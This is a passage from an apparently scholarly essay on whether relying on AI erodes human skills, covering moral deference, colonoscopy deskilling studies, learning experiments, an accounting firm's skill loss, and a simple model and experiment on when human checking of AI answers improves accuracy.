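Some losses are harder to foresee. In the nineteenth century, middle-class families who wanted to hear a Brahms symphony at home usually had to play it themselves, in an arrangement for four hands at one piano. The gramophone let them hear a real orchestra and far more music. Appiah suspects that they also lost something as listeners, because practising a piece had given them a close feel for how it was put together. The physicist Victor Weisskopf similarly told colleagues at MIT who brought him computer printouts that the computer understood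 the answer, "but I don't think you understand the answer". Working through a problem by hand had presumably taught physicists some physics, though nobody had listed this as a purpose of the calculation.

These cases make it hard to sort skills by what they produce, since the harm from dropping one may appear years later in a different task. But people can defend any skill by saying that it trains the mind, as teachers of Latin did for generations. It is fair to ask them to name the larger skill it supports and say how we would notice its decline. Reading scans might pass this test, because a clinic could measure whether doctors who read many scans are also better at explaining a tumour to a patient or planning an operation.

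Some small skills may also be worth learning even if they aren't worth keeping. Someone who learned long division at ten and has forgotten it by forty may still have the feel for numbers that it gave them. If so, there is more reason to worry about calculators in schools than in offices.

### Google Maps and Google Morals

Moral judgement looks like the clearest example of a skill that people shouldn't hand over, but it is hard to explain why. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. A user could ask whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering, and the app would give the answer. Hardly anyone objects to relying on a phone for directions, but many people, Howell included, think there is something wrong with relying on one for moral answers,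 even if everybody knows the app is reliable.

Howell does not object to advice. He says that a person *defers* when she forms a belief because somebody else holds it and keeps it for that reason. If a friend explains his reasons and she comes to see them for herself, she isn't deferring. Howell is less troubled by deference when a woman takes a scientist's word on whether an animal feels pain and then decides for herself whether to eat it, or when she asks a priest who shares her values how they apply to a lie she is tempted to tell. He is most troubled when someone defers to another person about which values to hold.

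Deferring to others about morality may seem odd because moral experts are hard to identify. Howell thinks this doesn't fully explain it, and gives the example of a man with amnesia. If the man discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. If he discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be odd to adopt that belief just because he once held it, even though he has no reason to think his former self lied. The comparison isn't perfect, since people are much more reliable about their wives' names than about abortion. But adopting the belief still seems odd if we suppose that his old moral views were sound.

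The philosopher Alison Hills explains the oddness by appealing to understanding, in an account she first published in 2009 and summarises in *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013). Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that it is wrong, and she can supply the reasons if told only that it is wrong. She can also do both for similar cases. An app that only answers "yes" or "no" gives its user none of these abilities, which usually take practice to acquire.

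Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because a person who understands one case is more likely to get the next one right. She also thinks an action has moral worth only if someone does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives a customer the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills still thinks children may trust what they are told, and so may adults who have good reason to think their own judgement is badly biased.

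Howell replies with invented characters. Ursula reliably treats people well and feels as she should about them, but she can't explain her reasons or follow anyone else's explanation. Urkel can explain any moral conclusion in detail, but he has no moral intuitions, so he got all his basic principles from the app. Ursula seems the better person, even though Urkel has the abilities Hills describes and she lacks most of them.

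Howell concludes that the trouble with deference concerns character. A generous woman believes she ought to give, wants to give, and is glad afterwards. Someone who gets the belief from an app may lack the desire and the gladness, and the belief may not connect with the rest of what she believes and feels. Howell finds fault with the person rather than her actions. He accepts that she should often defer anyway, because otherwise she may do something seriously wrong.

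Hills answers that other moral beliefs can be just as isolated. A man may "just see" that he should help the needy without caring much about it. She adds that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards the kind of character Howell admires. This seems right about someone who uses the answer to learn, but less convincing about someone who asks the app every time and never goes on to develop that character.

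### Defenders of moral deference

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that morality is special. She describes an engaged couple, Tom and Sara, who wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents to pay more for the wedding than hers, since his are richer. They stand to gain from one answer and don't trust themselves to judge, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Nobody would think worse of them for asking. If they kept thinking after hearing her answer, they might only talk themselves into the convenient conclusion.

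Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples are disturbing for other reasons. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save her. It is appalling that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Her mistake is accepting one person's word on a question that divides thoughtful people. She would be equally unwise to accept one expert's word about a painting whose authenticity other experts dispute.

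David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, published in 2014 as *A defense of moral deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to reduce their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes *requires* them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to take a patient off a ventilator and knows that a wiser colleague is more likely to get it right. If she insists on working it out for herself, she puts exercising her own moral judgment ahead of the patient. Blease makes a similar complaint about making doctors practise to the detriment of patients.

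Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about deference. Moral judgements normally go with emotions about the particular thing that is good or bad. Someone who defers may want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, without being moved by, for example, a patient's pain.

### Comparing a moral answer with a medical one

A doctor learns from an AI that an elderly woman has a tumour. She takes this on trust, and it is true. The woman's son asks the doctor not to tell his mother, who is frail and anxious. The doctor asks a moral app what to do, and its answer, that she should tell the woman, is also true. Does the doctor lack something in the second case that she doesn't lack in the first?

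The doctor may not know why she should tell the woman. Without the reason, she can't answer the son, and she will struggle to decide how much to say or what to do if the woman asks her to stop. Hills points out that acting well also takes know-how, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. But an app could give reasons too, and the doctor also needs to understand the tumour well enough to explain it. So in this respect the moral answer differs from the medical one only in degree.

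The difference more likely lies in whether the doctor cares. Howell mentions that the tennis champion Serena Williams apparently preferred shopping to tennis, which made her no less skilful. Similarly, a radiologist who finds tumours boring can still be excellent at the job. But someone who would rather go shopping than save a drowning child is not a good person, even if she saves the child efficiently. A doctor who tells the truth only because an app said so, and feels nothing for the woman who hears it, has missed part of what being good involves. So a correct moral belief can lack something that a correct diagnosis doesn't need. Still, the woman has heard the truth, and in a single case that surely matters more than her doctor's character.

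There is also a practical difference, which may be more important. The clinic can check its AI against biopsies, but moral answers have no comparable test. Howell and Sliwa both point out that people can still find moral advisers they have reason to trust. They can test an adviser on questions they are able to judge, then rely on her for harder ones. But this works only as long as people can judge some moral questions themselves. If everyone left moral questions to the app and the company that ran it changed its answers, nobody would be in a position to object. So even someone who cares only about right answers has a strong reason to want people to keep their moral judgement.

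### Moral deskilling

In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green defines moral deskilling as people losing skill at making moral decisions because they lack experience and practice. Green credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He expects moral deskilling to happen as people delegate decisions to AI, unless they work to prevent it.

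Sliwa's defence of deference gives this worry some unexpected support. She compares learning to apply a moral concept to learning to read X-rays, which takes seeing many of them before one can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. People who grew up with many siblings, for example, may be quicker to notice unfairness because they have had more practice. If moral judgement is like reading X-rays in this respect, it may also fade without practice. But this is only an analogy, and most people face small moral choices every day whether they want to or not, so they get more practice than the clinic's doctors get with scans.

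Explanations from an AI might not make up for the lost practice. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been humiliated may recognise humiliation at once where a more articulate colleague sees only a joke.

Noticing moral questions may be the part of the skill most at risk. An app answers the questions people ask it, so someone has to recognize when there is one to ask. Howell notes in a footnote that even Gary, who defers to the app as often as he can, needs a fairly sophisticated moral sense to know when to consult it. A doctor who always consulted the app about family disagreements might handle every open quarrel correctly but overlook the daughter who has said nothing because her brother is in the room.

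Taking advice can also improve a person's judgement. Sliwa describes a woman who can't tell when her emails are rude and asks a friend. As she sees which ones the friend objects to, she may get better at telling for herself. An AI could help people in the same way. Vallor considers moral "upskilling" alongside the loss of moral skills. The woman would probably learn more if she guessed whether an email was rude before she asked.

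### Political decisions

Citizens have to live under one another's moral judgements, so they have another reason to care how others form those judgements. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that explanations of the unease about moral deference based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail, and traces the unease to the way people govern moral life together. On a view of this kind, someone who takes all her moral beliefs on trust has stopped doing her share of that governing.

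In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much of that task people might hand over. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the Axios report described people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, who think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

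Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post that Castro quotes, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposed letting AI govern, but had a more mixed view of letting it do particular tasks. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he thought that giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs and write software from start to finish would often be desirable and would save lives. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. All three men work for competing AI companies, so their public statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

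Amodei's distinction is a version of the selective view, and it resembles the second class of fundamental skills. One good reason for it doesn't depend on anyone's character. If a town has to choose between closing its library and raising a tax, an AI might predict the effects of both perfectly and even be right about which is better. But the residents who lose have much more reason to accept the result if they had a say in it than if it simply came from a machine. Diagnosing a tumour is different because the patient doesn't need a say in whether she has one.

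The line between carrying out a task and governing is harder to draw. An AI that drafts the town's budget is carrying out a task. But if the councillors approve its draft every year, they may forget how the budget works, until they can't change one part without wrecking another. They would still hold a vote, and nobody would have decided to let AI govern the town. But the vote wouldn't mean much unless at least some of the councillors could write a different budget.

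## Does using AI make people less competent?

All four views depend partly on whether using AI makes people less competent. Even someone who holds the outcome view has to plan for a day when the AI is down, and so needs to know how much skill the clinic's doctors would lose.

An ideal experiment would test a large group of doctors without AI, give AI to a random half of them for a few years, and then test everyone without it, once straight away and again some months later. The best-known studies each do part of this. Researchers who followed experienced workers in their real jobs had no randomly chosen comparison group without AI. The randomized experiments were mostly short and involved learners or paid volunteers.

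### Endoscopists in Poland

Much of the alarm about experts losing competence comes from one study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a useful measure of skill because patients whose doctors have high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

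Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor could use the software, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

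That is a fall of about a fifth in three months, whereas the imaginary clinic's doctors took years to fall by an eighth. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be very small or much larger than measured. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062). They found cancer in six patients before the software arrived and eight afterwards. If they did get worse, it was apparently at finding the less dangerous growths.

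Zhou's main worry is that the earlier and later patients may have differed. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised detection, so this difference makes the result more convincing. But there may be other differences nobody recorded, and Zhou says it isn't clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. There was also no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter would look like an effect of AI.

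The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. A doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas even if her skill hasn't changed. In an earlier experiment with colonoscopy videos, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who carried that habit over to examinations without the software would miss more adenomas, but a reminder to search the whole screen might correct this. We can't tell from the detection rate whether the Polish doctors could no longer find the adenomas or were just not looking as hard.

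In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who trust the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. That is possible, but none of the outcomes Zhou lists would show whether it happened.

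In a reply printed with the letter, three researchers from the Polish study described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for well-designed trials. They also pointed out that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

### Endoscopists in Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote that reply, also worked on a Norwegian trial that looked for a loss of skill after the AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. Each doctor worked without the AI, then with it, then without it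 again, aiming to do at least 100 examinations in each phase.

The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The overall rise from 31.9% to 36.3% nearly vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, so the 36.3% mostly reflects the other four, who had higher rates from the start.

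Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill, though more exactly, any change was too small for a trial of this size to detect. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 0.93 times their odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a detection rate that fell from 28% to about 23%, rose to about 31%, or ended anywhere in between. It excludes a fall in the odds as large as the Polish one (an odds ratio of 0.69, after adjustment), but not a smaller loss that would still matter to patients.

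The two results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors also did dozens of examinations without AI in the final phase, so a dip in the first few weeks might not have shown in the average.

The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, the software mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than a centimetre, including many of 5 millimetres or less. If relying on AI made doctors worse at finding tiny adenomas alone, the Polish measure would detect the decline but the Norwegian one mostly wouldn't. Norwegian doctors also estimated the size of polyps by eye and didn't need a laboratory to confirm what the polyps were. An inexperienced doctor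 who overestimates sizes would therefore appear to find more.

Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much. It didn't raise their detection rate while they had it, and some doctors found its warning sound disturbing. If they mostly ignored it, they would have kept practising the skill it might have replaced. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens to experts who do rely on AI.

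In the final phase, the inexperienced doctors also saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, a group less likely to have a polyp of the required size. Both changes would have made the doctors look better than they were. The researchers adjusted for both, but couldn't adjust for differences that the registry doesn't record.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 examinations, matching those done with AI to those done without it by the patients' recorded characteristics. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the results, reports no decline in performance in the examinations done without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved even in these examinations, while those with lower starting rates neither improved nor declined.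 The editorial treats this as reassuring, but warns that the research team included developers of the software.

Critics of the Japanese study noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the study, because matching was supposed to make the groups comparable. The better doctors might also have improved over three years without help from AI.

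| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were fairly inexperienced | One centre's doctors, grouped by their earlier detection rates |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 with and without AI | More than 4,700 with and without AI |
| When researchers measured unaided skill | In the three months after AI arrived, while doctors still used it for other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI | Over three years, while doctors still used AI for other patients |
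| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline, and the better doctors improved |
| Main weakness | Different patients before and after, and no doctors without AI to compare | Experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so may not have relied on it | Patient groups differed, and the AI's developers took part |

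Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors switched between working with and without AI, but the researchers found no decline. So the timing of the test can't be the whole explanation for the Polish result. Doctors' skills may dip in the first few months and recover as they get used to the software, or the Polish decline may have been partly chance. A trial that randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI could help settle the question. For now, the only evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is one uncontrolled comparison, and two other studies did not find the effect.

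### Pupils who got the answers

Learners risk never acquiring a skill, rather than losing one they have, and researchers have studied this risk in randomized experiments. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in three grades. One group practised mathematics in the ordinary way. A second had a GPT-4 chatbot that would solve the problems for them. A third had a GPT-4 tutor that probed what they knew and helped them fill the gaps instead of giving them the answers.

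*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that pupils' practice scores were 48% higher with an unrestricted chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with an AI tutor. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

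The experiment was randomized, so it is good evidence that the unrestricted chatbot caused the lower marks. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but showed no significant gain in the exam. Practice scores rose with both kinds of AI while exam marks did not, so the practice scores were almost useless as a guide to learning.

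The experiment doesn't show that the pupils lost anything they already knew, or that they stayed behind. They were learning new material, and a few more lessons might have let them catch up. Another randomized trial, by André Barcaui, found some evidence of lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after they did coursework with AI.

AI can also get in the way of learning facts. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read up on a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning and learned less, and their advice was shorter and less helpful. The researchers think this is because people who use Google have to open several pages and put the information together themselves, while the AI does that for its users.

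The evidence about programmers is thinner. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning a software library, a collection of ready-made code. Other researchers cite the study to support worries about deskilling, but note that its sample was small. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with junior developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading documentation and working through their own errors. In 12 of the 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI had already told them. But people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and nobody tested these developers without AI. The interviews are therefore better evidence that AI has changed how junior developers learn than that they end up knowing less.

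### After ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 paid volunteers in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 problems with fractions. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12, and could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

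This first experiment had a flaw that the researchers spotted themselves. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass with the AI's help. So the exclusions removed more weak participants from the group without AI, which raised that group's average.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions first. The AI group still did worse at the end, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). The AI group also skipped slightly more often (10% against 7%), but that difference could easily have been chance. In a third experiment, with 201 people and reading-comprehension questions, the AI group again did worse alone (76% correct against 89%) and skipped more often (8% against 1%). The lower scores appeared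 in all three experiments, but the evidence that people give up more easily is less consistent.

Missed practice probably explains part of the results. The group without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers. The AI group can't have lost a skill the way an out-of-practice pilot does, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes.

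Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might also stop trying. Someone who has watched an AI solve problems in seconds may find working alone unusually slow and tiring. And someone who hasn't struggled through any problems doesn't find out that she can solve them. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would have helped, because if it had done as badly as the AI group, missed practice would be enough to explain the result.

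The volunteers also had little reason to persist, because they knew their pay didn't depend on getting answers right and they could skip problems without penalty. A student with an exam to pass might try harder. And because the test came immediately after the AI was taken away, the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they mostly got direct answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The few who ignored the assistant did best, at 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the first test, so differences in ability probably don't explain all of the gap. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who copied answers may have cared less about the task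 from the beginning.

### Workers who learned from AI

Tsipursky contrasts the mathematics pupils with a field study suggesting that "inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with help from AI". That study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), examined 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents improved most.

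Brynjolfsson and colleagues used occasional AI outages to test whether agents had learned anything or were just relying on the AI. During the outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, agents had to write their own replies. Those who had been using the AI still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The gain grew with time using the AI, from almost nothing after one month to a clear improvement after three.

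The outages are a good test because they took away the AI without anyone planning it. But they were rare, so the estimates are rough, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the problem in each chat had been solved, so a short chat could mean that the agent was good or that the customer gave up. The study therefore provides some evidence that the agents learned to work faster, but not that they gave better answers without the AI.

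Tsipursky's description also slightly overstates the analysis behind it. The outage comparison groups agents by how often they followed the AI's suggestions, not by experience. Agents who had often followed them became faster even when the AI was down, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Both groups had spent a few more months in the job, so that alone is less likely to explain the gain. But keener agents may have both followed the suggestions more often and learned faster.

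Agents may also have learned so much from the AI partly because they'd had little chance to learn from anyone else. Before it was introduced, managers trained them in short weekly sessions, going over a few of their chats and often just telling them to be quicker. The AI gave specific suggestions during the conversation, and agents could see how the customer reacted.

### The accountants who forgot

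The accountants mentioned earlier show how relying on software can affect competence over several years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008, the firm used a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. These lose value each year, and the rules for recording the loss differ between a company's accounts and its tax return. The program did the calculations, applied changes in the law and produced finished tax reports. The firm relied on it for seven years, although some retellings wrongly say more than a decade.

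By the outcome view's standard, this was a success, because the program made almost no mistakes and the tax office asked fewer questions. The accountants gradually stopped checking the program's reports and seldom used the feature that explained its calculations. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant copied the program's suggested reply. The firm had assigned one employee to keep up with the rules and teach them to the others, but another accountant remembered not paying attention in the training sessions, reasoning that the program already covered everything.

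In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that didn't do this work. They hadn't realised how much the accountants depended on the old one, and the employee who knew the rules best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, because the old program had always done it and the accountants no longer knew it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the program.

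The accountants had forgotten how to do the work, and also that part of it existed. A test that gave them a depreciation problem to solve might have missed the second kind of forgetting. A worker can look up a calculation she has forgotten, but only if she knows it is necessary.

The accountants did recover. They studied the law and the old program's manual, worked backwards from its past reports, and attended training that the firm now made compulsory. They also had experts to consult. By mid-2017, after around two years, their skills were clearly improving.

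The case has limits as evidence. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied the firm after the program was gone, so they had to rely on people's memories of what they used to know. Only four of the 16 people they interviewed had lost skills themselves. Two of those four had joined around the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the work, so the firm's loss was partly never-skilling. The program also followed fixed rules and wasn't AI in today's sense. Still, the evidence of consequences is more convincing than interviews alone would be, because outsiders found the errors and the firm had to correct them.

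### How long the loss lasts, and how far it spreads

The randomized experiments are good evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them, but much weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts. Pupils who did badly in one exam could revise for the next, and the volunteers who skipped fractions may have recovered the same day. The accountants' loss did last, but we can't tell from their case how often the same thing happens elsewhere. For experts more generally, Sánchez is right that the medical evidence for harm comes from "single or design-limited studies", which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

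Skills generally fade without practice, so some lasting loss would not be surprising. It is still uncertain how fast this happens and how much practice would prevent it. Doctors who use AI for half their patients still practise without it on the other half, while the accountants had stopped practising almost completely.

The loss may not spread to basic abilities such as working memory, which Cash and colleagues expect to be more robust because they are hard to change. People who train on memory tasks usually get better at those tasks and not at much else. If months of training do so little to improve an ability, letting an AI do some of the work may not damage it much. That is a sensible guess, but an ability that is hard to improve isn't necessarily hard to harm. The researchers also mention that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, so a child who used AI to avoid much of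 the work of school might miss some of that gain. Cash and colleagues leave open whether AI use does more damage in early childhood than it does later.

Appiah and Ferdman worry most about people losing judgement, imagination or the ability to think. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the accountants' case shows such a loss, since they concern detecting growths in the bowel and knowing depreciation rules. The fall in persistence that Liu and colleagues report comes closest to a general loss, because someone who gives up easily will do worse at many tasks. But giving up is more a habit than an ability, and their evidence covers only the few minutes after people lost access to the AI.

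### Copying and learning

The evidence on whether people should rely on AI less is mixed. The mathematics pupils did worse after using a chatbot that gave them answers, and the volunteers who copied answers did worse than those who asked for hints. But among the customer-support agents, the ones who seemed to learn from the AI were those who followed its suggestions most.

Tsipursky suggests that the effect depends on what people do with the AI's answer. A customer-service agent reads a suggested reply, decides whether to send it, perhaps changes it, and then sees how the customer responds. On average the agents used only 38% of the suggestions, so they were still exercising judgement most of the time. A pupil who copies the solution to an equation makes no decision and learns nothing from whether it is right. The tasks also differ, because people can learn to reply well to an angry customer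 by imitation, whereas copying the answer to one equation doesn't help with the next.

Cash and colleagues mention early evidence that fits this explanation. People who used AI for feedback on their work, or for examples to imitate, sometimes did better afterwards even without it. A doctor could use detection software the same way, by searching the screen herself before checking what the software had marked. This would give her practice and immediate feedback on every patient, which she wouldn't get if she waited for the software to mark something and looked only there.

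Researchers have properly tested only part of this explanation. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to different kinds of AI, so their experiment shows that the tool's design affected how much pupils learned. In the other studies, people chose how to use the AI. To find out whether the way experts use AI protects their skills, researchers could tell randomly chosen endoscopists to search before they look at the software's marks, let the others use the software as they like, and test both groups without it a year later.

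## Do people catch the AI's errors?

The oversight view depends on people catching the AI's errors, but a doctor who has kept all her skill may still miss them. She may also overrule the AI when it is right. Whether her checking improves the results depends on how often she makes each mistake.

### When checking helps

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person checks every answer and has the last word. She corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its right answers. Out of all cases, she corrects (1 − *a*)*c* and spoils *af*, so the final accuracy is

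*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

and checking raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*.

A person who checks an AI's answers can lower accuracy even if she catches many of its errors. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and she corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly overrules only 3% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases, she corrects 200 of the AI's 500 errors but wrongly overrules 285 of its 9,500 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%.

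The AI's right answers outnumber its errors by 19 to 1, so she has 19 times as many chances to introduce an error as to fix one. To fix as many errors as she introduces, she would have to be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one, but she is only about 13 times as likely. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with this checker | Share of right answers she could overrule and still break even |
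| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 94.15% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 96.4% | 0.4% |

A person whose skill stays the same improves the results until the AI is about 93% accurate, then makes them worse. This is why the clinic's doctor could catch eight of the ten cancers the AI missed, and the clinic could still miss one more cancer than it would have using the AI alone.

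The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The checker in the example adds 285 errors to remove 200, so her work is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are, on average, at least one and a half times as harmful as those she adds. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary second test. A doctor who only called extra women back could therefore lower the clinic's accuracy and still do more good than harm.

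The condition also leaves out the time she spends checking, and it treats *c* and *f* as fixed. In practice, she can spoil fewer right answers by overruling the AI only when she is sure, but then she will probably correct fewer errors too. Both numbers also depend on when and how she sees the AI's answer.

### Four thousand questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Many of the questions resembled the work of overseeing an AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out an order or whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

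Without any help, the groups got 62.5% of the questions right, while the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. They often missed different questions. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Anyone who could always tell which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%.

These figures fit the condition above. The people correctly answered about 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but incorrectly answered about 24% of those it got right. Replacing Sonnet's answers with theirs would therefore have corrected many errors but lowered overall accuracy.

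A second AI would have added less than people did. On the questions the researchers set aside for testing, choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash had it would have given a score of 74.9%, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. Pairing either model with people would have given 78% or 79%. This is evidence against leaving all the checking to machines, at least with these two models. People were particularly good at recognising dangerous instructions. In one set of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. They were also more cautious about safe tasks, refusing 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted.

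Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
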